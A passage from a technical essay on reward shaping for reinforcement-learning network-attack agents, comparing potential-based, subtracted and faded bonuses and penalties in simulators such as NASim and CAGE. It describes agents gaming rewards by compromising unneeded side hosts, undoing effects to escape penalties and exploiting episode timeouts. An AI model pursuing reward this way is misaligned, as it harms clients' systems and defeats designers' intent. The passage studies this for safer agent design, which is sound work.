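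Suppose the agent holds the pivot. Taking the goal next gives a task return of 99, while taking the side host first gives 97.01. If the agent plans to go straight to the goal, the program cuts the side host's bonus from 5 to just under the threshold of 1.99, the difference between the two returns. The pivot keeps its full bonus of 5 because taking it is the best move anyway. If the agent instead plans to take the side host first, the program adds 3.01 for going straight to the goal, which makes the two choices equal.

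The guarantee then depends on how training resolves such ties. The proof assumes that training never settles on a policy if changing one action would be no worse under the current policy and strictly better under the changed one. This assumption excludes the detour, which becomes slightly worse than going straight to the goal once the agent switches to the direct route. The method also needs reasonably accurate estimates, which agents lack early in training.

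This correction reduces the difference between the two plans from 1.99, which a potential would preserve, to an arbitrarily small constant (10⁻⁷ in the experiments). The direct attack is still optimal, but a slightly suboptimal agent could easily compromise the side host.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) instead fades the bonus out during training. The agent learns separate values for the bonus and adds them to its task values when it chooses an action, multiplied by a weight w that falls from 1 to 0. In the example, going to the goal scores 99 and taking the side host scores 97.01 + 5w, so the agent prefers the side host until w drops below 0.40, about 60 per cent of the way through a steady fade. The weight must reach zero early enough to leave the agent time to correct its behaviour before training ends. *A Unified Framework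 for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* therefore classes the method as recovering the optimal policy rather than preserving it throughout.

How fast to fade the bonus depends on how good it is. On a grid of four squares, Behboudian and colleagues got the best results by fading misleading advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. They also found an error in an earlier method that learned a potential from arbitrary advice. That potential depended on the action as well as the state, so shaping subtracted different amounts from different actions and could change which one was best. Their correction restored the guarantee, but good advice then slowed learning.

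The table gives the shaping reward at each step of the detour for the bonus of 5.

| Repair | Taking the pivot | Taking the side host | Taking the goal | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Potential | 4.95 | 4.90 | −10 | The bonus depends only on the state |
| Subtract at the end | 5 | 5 | −10.15 | The bonus does not depend on later actions |
| Subtract one step later | 5 | −0.05 | −5.05 | The bonus does not depend on later actions |
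| Correct with value estimates | 5 | just under 1.99 | 0 | Training settles only on stable policies |
| Fade out | 5w | 5w | 0 | w reaches zero well before training ends |

In Montezuma's Revenge, where agents rarely score without an exploration bonus, securing the guarantees could lower scores. Subtracting the bonus one step later gave lower scores than leaving it uncorrected. Fading the bonus out worked well at first, but scores fell as its weight approached zero and did not recover. The correction based on value estimates did better than both, but only a version that phased it in gradually clearly beat the plain bonus. Attack agents on small networks need a bonus less, so these repairs would probably hurt their performance less.

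### When the task pays for side hosts

All these repairs require the designer to separate the task reward from the bonus. Simon and colleagues' reward formula for StochNASim uses a single host-value term for both the 100 for a target and the 5 for any other host. Subtracting that term at the end would cancel the reward for the targets too. Only the action costs would remain, so the optimal agent would stop immediately if it could.

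Suppose the designer decides that the 5 belongs to the task. In the three-host network, the direct attack then has a task return of 102.01 and the detour 104.99, and shaping cannot change that difference of 2.98. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the ranking of policies stays the same whether or not the potential is good. Shaping also preserves the ranking if the designer chose the task badly, so a good potential would only help the agent learn the detour sooner.

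That compromise is not goal-irrelevant under the definition used so far, because it raises the task return. A designer who meant the reward of 5 only as encouragement has to remove it from the task reward before shaping.

### Ties

A task reward can also fail to discourage the agent from compromising side hosts, even when it adds nothing for compromising them. Suppose actions carry no penalty and γ is 1, so the direct attack and the detour both return 100. With thirteen side hosts, the agent can compromise any of 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets, and every choice is optimal. The theorem still holds at γ = 1 if episodes end with zero potential, and *TACO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, relies on this case. Shaping therefore lowers all 8,192 returns by the same amount and leaves them tied.

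Language-model training that rewards only the captured flag has the same problem, since short and long successful runs earn the same total reward. The correction based on value estimates doesn't help either, because it is designed to keep equally good actions equal. Fading may be worse, because if an agent learned to take side hosts while the bonus was active, training doesn't push it to stop once the bonus is gone. Its task return is already as high as possible.

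The designer can break the tie between the direct attack and the detour by changing the task, either by discounting future rewards or by penalizing each action. With γ = 0.99 and no action penalty, the direct attack returns 99 and the detour 98.01. With γ = 1 and a penalty of 1 per action, they return 98 and 97. Both changes assume that the episode ends at the goal. If it continues, the agent can compromise side hosts afterwards without delaying the goal reward, so the designer has to penalize an exploit more than waiting.

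### Why a working penalty cannot be a potential

A designer who chooses a potential-based penalty for safety cannot use it to keep the agent away from side hosts. The penalty would have to change the optimal policy so that the agent leaves alone a host it would otherwise take, and potential-based rewards never change the optimal policy.

If each side host the agent holds has a potential of −k, and the potential returns to zero at the end, then taking a side host gives a shaping reward of −0.99k with a discount factor of 0.99. Taking the goal on the next step gives k, which is worth 0.99k after discounting. The two rewards cancel, so the penalty does not lower the total return of any plan, however large k is. It might still deter an agent that has not yet learned that the later reward cancels it.

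The same thing happens by accident if a designer runs every extra reward through one of the subtraction methods. These methods cancel negative rewards as well as positive ones, so at the end of the episode they would cancel a penalty for touching a honeypot. The designer has to add penalties to the task reward before shaping it.

An agent can also escape a penalty because of how the designer measures harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses agents that do this by undoing their effects. If a simulator lets the attacker release hosts and penalizes only those still held at the end, the agent can break in, collect its bonus and withdraw. Penalizing each compromise when it happens prevents this, but it also gives the agent no reason to clean up, which a client may well want it to do. The paper describes allowing desirable undoing without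 the undesirable kind as an unsolved problem.

### How large the penalty must be

If a side host gives the agent a reward of v and a penalty of k that it never gets back, the direct attack is optimal when v − k is below the threshold. With v = 5 in the three-host network, k must exceed 3.01. Discovery bonuses can raise the penalty needed. In the 37-host network under NASim's default rewards, the detour that revealed ten new hosts returned 16.73 and the direct attack returned 9, so the penalty for that side host would have to exceed 7.73.

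If the penalty k applies to the pivot too, k also has an upper limit. Without a bonus for the pivot, the direct attack returns 97.01 − k. An agent that may quit can get 0 by doing nothing, so k must stay below 97.01. A bonus of v for the pivot raises the limit by v. The limit falls quickly as the route gets longer, because the penalty applies to every pivot host. It is about 31 with three pivots in a row and 8.4 with ten.

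*RLVP* (2026), a paper on combining penalties with outcome rewards, calls the extreme case an "inaction trap". When the researchers trained agents on a penalty with no reward for success, the agents' success rate fell to zero in every run. They advise letting the outcome reward drive the learning and pairing each penalty with credit for the desired behavior. On a network, a positive potential for each pivot host could provide some of that credit without changing the optimal policy.

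Applying the same penalty to every ordinary host achieves little. If each of these hosts gives the agent a bonus v and a penalty k, the designer could get the same result by setting the bonus to v − k. A penalty is more useful when it varies between hosts.

A client and a tester normally agree in advance which machines are in scope, so the designer can penalize the agent only for compromising machines outside it. If the agent can reach the goal without leaving the scope, the best permitted attack never incurs the penalty, so k can be as large as the designer likes. If every route to the goal goes through a forbidden machine, a large k makes giving up optimal, which is what the client would want.

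A scope penalty works only if the agent can observe which hosts are in scope. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the only gateway is out of scope, and the agent can't find out before attacking it. A penalty of 1,000 then lowers the agent's expected return by 100, more than the 97.01 it could gain, so it does nothing. Including each host's scope status in the agent's observations removes this problem. A scope penalty also doesn't discourage attacks on side hosts that are in scope but unneeded. To penalize those attacks, the designer has to know which hosts the goal requires.

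### What is left to the designer

Arguably, none of these limits is a fault in shaping. A shaping method should help an agent learn the task it was given, and changing the task would override the choice of the person who set it. Preserving the task is enough if it is well chosen.

This division of labor is sound, but the designer still has to decide whether ordinary hosts have value in themselves, penalize unneeded actions so that plans with and without them don't tie, and set a penalty for touching machines the client wants left alone. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that a task reward can reasonably specify which effects belong to the task but cannot be expected to list everything an agent should not do. That is a serious objection to relying on the task reward for a household robot, but it is weaker for penetration testing because the side effect at issue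 is a single, countable kind of event that simulators already record.

In the three-host network, the detour lowers the agent's return by only 1.97 out of 97.01, or 2 per cent, and potential-based shaping can't widen that margin. If a needless break-in could put a hospital's systems out of action, 2 per cent understates the harm. A lasting penalty of 20 for compromising the side host would raise the margin to 21.77.

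## What agents learn in practice, as against what is optimal

A 2 per cent margin is also a concern because training seldom ends exactly at the optimal policy. The theorem establishes which policy is optimal, but not which policy the agent has when the designer stops training or how many hosts it breaks into before then. Break-ins during training matter if the agent trains on real machines, keeps learning after release, or still tends to compromise unneeded hosts when training stops.

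### Starting values and early habits

Some learning algorithms keep a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After every action, the best known of them, Q-learning, moves the estimate toward

r + γ × (highest estimate in the next state),

where r is the reward the agent has just received. Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives potential-based shaping. The other receives only the task reward, but each of its estimates starts higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both learners change their estimates by the same amount at every step. The first has γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in its reward. The second has γΦ(s′) in its estimate for the next state and Φ(s) in the estimate it is correcting, so the difference between target and estimate is the same.

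The two tables therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect an agent that chooses actions by comparing their estimates, as nearly all agents do. The result holds for several related algorithms, but only if the potential is fixed. Of the two learners Schwartz tested, it applies directly to the one that used a table and only loosely to the one that used a neural network.

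On the three-host network, a potential of 5 for each non-goal host is thus equivalent to initial estimates of 0 before the agent takes the pivot, 5 once it holds the pivot, and 10 once it also holds the side host. Suppose each new target completely replaces the old estimate, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate 95 per cent of the time and a random action otherwise. Once it holds the pivot, it can attack either the goal or the side host.

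The estimates for both actions start at 5, so the agent is equally likely to choose either one first. If it takes the side host, the estimate for that action becomes −1 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. The estimate for attacking the goal directly is still 5, so the agent takes the side host again in the next episode. By then it has learned that it can take the goal from there, and the estimate for the side host rises to 97.01. A direct attack is worth 99, but the agent learns this only when it tries one at random, which happens in 2.5 per cent of episodes. On average, it takes the side host in 40 episodes first.

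Without shaping, the estimate for the side host would fall from 0 to −1 after the first try, and the agent would normally attack the goal directly in the next episode. The table compares four added rewards for an agent whose first choice was the side host. (These are calculations, not results from trained agents.)

| Added reward | Episodes with the side host before the first direct attack | Choice after learning |
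|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 | direct |
| Potential of 5 for the pivot only | about 1 | direct |
| Potential of 5 for every non-goal host | about 40 | direct |
| One-off bonus of 5 | about 40 | side host first |

Early in training, the potential that counts every host is no better than the plain bonus. The agent forms a habit of compromising unneeded hosts whenever the potential per host is above 1.02, well below the 1.99 at which a plain bonus changes the optimal policy. A smaller learning rate would make the habit last longer, because one direct attack would no longer raise the goal's estimated value above the detour's. A potential that counts only the pivot avoids the problem, but the designer has to know which host is the pivot.

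Wiewiora warns more generally that if the value estimates start too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The time grows only polynomially if the estimates start high and actions have deterministic outcomes. High estimates speed up the search by making untried actions look attractive, but on a network those actions include breaking into side hosts.

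### Shifting the potential by a constant

A designer can add a constant K to the potential of every state except those that end the episode. This changes the reward by (γ − 1)K on each ordinary step and by −K on the last step, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Müller and Kudenko show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the choice of K can still determine whether an agent learns at all.

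An agent tends to repeat an action if the first try raises its estimate. Whether it does depends partly on the potential, but also on where the estimates start and on any reward that comes with every step. Müller and Kudenko derive a shift that cancels both:

K = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀,

where r is the usual reward per step and Q₀ the starting estimate.

The first test used a table-based learner that had to cross a grid from one corner to the opposite one. The potential used the true distance to the goal, γ was 0.95, and each setting had five runs of 250,000 steps. When the only task reward came at the goal, the agents learned the optimal policy only if the shift in the potential matched their starting estimates, which were −1, 0 or 1. When the two didn't match, the agents didn't improve, even though the potential led directly to the goal.

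They then used DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on two standard control problems. They ran each setting ten times, with γ = 0.99.

| | Cart Pole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | Build up enough speed to drive out of a valley |
| Task reward per step | +1 | −1 |
| Step limit | 500 | 200 |
| Potential | Higher when the pole is more upright | Higher at greater speed |
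| Shifts that worked | Zero or upward | Zero or down by 100 |
| Other shifts | Downward shifts left performance near zero | No reliable solution |

In Mountain Car, the downward shift of 100 gave the best policies, as the formula predicts for a reward of −1 per step. In Cart Pole, the size of the shift hardly mattered as long as it was not downward. The formula is only a guide for neural networks, which have no single starting estimate because training on one state also changes the estimates for others.

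Attack agents usually lose 1 or more per action, so the formula would give them a large downward shift too. On the three-host network the shift is K = −100, which adds 1 to every ordinary step and cancels the penalty for acting. But that penalty helps discourage the agent from attacking side hosts early in training. With a potential of 0.5 per host and no shift, the first attempt on the side host earns a reward of −0.51, and the agent turns to the goal. With the shift, the reward is +0.49, and the agent gets into the habit of attacking the side host. The optimal policy is the same in both cases.

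Step limits are a further difficulty. After a large downward shift, the agent receives a large positive shaping reward whenever an episode ends, even if it ends by running out of time. In some of Müller and Kudenko's runs in the grid with −1 per step, the agent learned to return to a square where an earlier episode had timed out, and never reached the goal within the training budget. Müller and Kudenko therefore expect the method to work less well when episodes are short. Janisch and colleagues' limit of 20 steps in NASimEmu would be a hard case.

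### Evidence from agents that defend networks

The closest experiments in network security are on training defenders. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) retrained the winning defender from CAGE 2 with penalties of different sizes. They trained each version 15 times and scored every version with the original penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10. The table gives average scores over 100 steps, where higher is better.

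| Penalties in training | Against B-line | Against meander |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 10 (original) | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| 0.1, 10, 100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Dividing every reward by 10 can't change which policy is optimal, but it made the defender's losses two and a half times as large against the attacker that explores the whole network. This was probably because the smaller penalties gave the learner too weak a signal. The change in the last row is harder to interpret because it also alters the task. Adding a reward of 0.1 for uneventful steps made no significant difference, and a curiosity bonus did not improve on the original defender. The same researchers later called these results inconclusive, partly because they had scored the agents only by reward.

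Bates and colleagues corrected this in their 2026 study by counting compromised hosts. They used two simulators. In Yawning Titan, the hosts form a line, and the attacker tries to take the next one on 90 per cent of steps. MiniCAGE is a faster version of CAGE 2 with 13 hosts and an attacker called B-line. After training, each defender played 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. To measure risk, they also averaged the worst 5 per cent of results. In the table, lower numbers are better, and "worst outcome" means the loss of every host in Yawning Titan and the disruption of the operational server in MiniCAGE.

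| Reward in training | Yawning Titan, average | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no host is compromised | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| The same, and −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| −1 per compromised host | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Detailed reward with penalties for actions | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

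The first two rewards clearly perform best in Yawning Titan. In MiniCAGE they are slightly better on average, but the detailed reward does better in the worst cases, so the claim that sparse rewards lower risk holds in only one of the two simulators.

In Yawning Titan, defenders trained with two rewards that share an optimal policy learned different behavior. When the attacker moves first in each step, a defender that always cleans up at once gets the highest possible total whether it is rewarded +1 for a clean network or penalized 1 for each compromised host. This shared optimum follows from the definitions of the rewards; Bates and colleagues don't point it out. On networks of 50 hosts where the defender could also place decoys, all 25 defenders trained with the +1 reward reached that policy. None of the 25 trained with the penalty did, and on average they let the attacker hold 12.5 hosts.

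Bates and colleagues found that adding constants to the sparse reward on a ten-host network also caused large changes in performance at first. In theory these shifts are harmless there, because every episode has the same length. The team traced the changes to the learning program, which capped the combined size of two updates, one to the policy and one to the estimates of future reward. A constant made the second update so large that the cap left the policy update very small. After they separated the two updates and retuned the program, at least 23 of 25 runs found the optimal policy at every shift they tried, provided the order of moves was fixed.

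### What carries over to attackers

Two rewards with the same optimal policy can produce very different agents, in attack as well as in defense. An attack agent trained with a potential-based bonus could compromise more unneeded hosts than one trained on the task reward alone, or fewer, and the theorem doesn't determine which. Attack agents can also be evaluated the same way as defense agents, by counting compromised hosts instead of adding up rewards.

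The total number of compromises is a less useful measure of an attacker than of a defender. Every compromise is bad for the defender, but an attacker needs its pivot hosts, so researchers have to count the hosts it doesn't need separately. In MiniCAGE, under the reward for a clean network, the attacker gained full control of user machines 20.6 times per episode, of enterprise hosts 1.3 times and of the operational server 0.3 times. Under the detailed reward, the figures were 4.2, 21.8 and 8.1. The totals are 22 and 34, but the larger difference is in which kinds of hosts were compromised. The attacker disrupted the server more often under the first reward (0.28 times per episode against 0.03), although it gained control of the server less often.

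The advantage of sparse rewards probably does not carry over to attackers, because they start far from their goal. Bates and colleagues leave open whether anyone can construct a suitable potential for a defender that sees only part of the network. Partial visibility is less of an obstacle for attackers, since a potential can be built from NASim's discovery bonus.

Other work on defenders looks at training speed rather than the final policy. Dasgupta (2026), in *Improving Resilience Against Cyber-attacks via Reward-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, found that a defender trained faster when its rewards included information about important and compromised hosts. This is compatible with the Yawning Titan results, because a reward can speed up early learning and still lead to a worse final policy.

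There is little evidence from attack agents on what they learn in practice. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained a language model to gain administrator rights on single Linux machines, using four different rewards. At their best, the four versions succeeded on 87 to 90 per cent of unfamiliar machines. Success had fallen for all four by the fixed end point of training, when the two versions with a bonus tied to the number of rounds were 8 percentage points below their counterparts without it (75 against 83 per cent, and 79 against 87 per cent). The effect of the bonus therefore depended heavily on when training stopped. Each task had only one machine, so the agents had no unneeded hosts to compromise.

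### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains an attack agent with a potential-based bonus and counts the hosts it compromises. Several studies have part of it:

- Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, come closest. They used potential-based shaping to speed up training in which attackers and defenders repeatedly learn to beat each other. Their abstract mentions no count of compromised hosts.
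- *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (2025) compares raw and shaped rewards for both sides, and reports that shaping made training faster and steadier but could also alter the agents' behavior. It does not single out side hosts.
- *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) uses a potential and gives all end states the same value, as the theorem requires without discounting. Its task is to harden a network, not to attack one.
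- Nyberg and colleagues subtracted 1 from their attacker's reward for each step that was not a goal. Its average return was −301, against −717 for the best search method. But each host held data the attacker was meant to reach, so the figures measure wasted steps rather than unneeded hosts, and there was no bonus to compare.

The full experiment would train agents on the same set of networks under five conditions: no added reward, a small one-off bonus per host, a large one, and the potential-based version of each bonus. The small bonus should fall below the threshold at which a side host becomes worth taking, and the large one above it. In Simon and colleagues' NASimJax, that threshold was roughly 6.5, so bonuses of 3 and 10 would do. The experiment would also have to switch off the discovery reward of 1, because it is a second bonus with effects of its own. NASimJax suits the test because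 it is fast and generates networks of 16 to 40 hosts, which leaves room for many side hosts. A smaller alternative is the network in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), which has two subnets of five hosts and requires the agent to steal data from one server. Its reward is already close to a pure task reward, with 100 for success, −1 per step and extra penalties for failed actions and false positives.

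The researcher would record the number of side hosts compromised in each episode throughout training, and again afterwards with random exploration turned off. The researcher would also need to record success rate and task return separately. An agent that fails early may compromise few side hosts because it compromises few hosts of any kind, so a fair comparison requires agents with equal success rates as well as equal amounts of training. With 25 runs per reward, as in the 2026 study of defenders, the researcher could tell whether a difference was larger than the variation between runs.

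The hardest part is deciding which hosts count as side hosts. If the agent can see the whole network, the researcher can compute the best attack under the task reward and count every compromised host outside it as a side host. If the agent has to explore, some of those extra break-ins are a reasonable part of searching for the target. Agents trained without any bonus are then the better baseline, although some of their break-ins may also be mistakes.

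The theory predicts the final result for only one of the four bonuses. The large one-off bonus should lead to more side compromises as the agents get better at collecting reward. With the other three, the optimal policy compromises no side hosts, and any side compromises that remain after training come from the learning process. The calculation for the three-host network suggests that the large potential would produce many side compromises early on and fewer later. The experiment would have to measure how quickly they decline and whether they reach the level of the agents without a bonus before training normally stops. Further runs could test whether shifting the potentials, which helped in Mountain Car, slows that decline.
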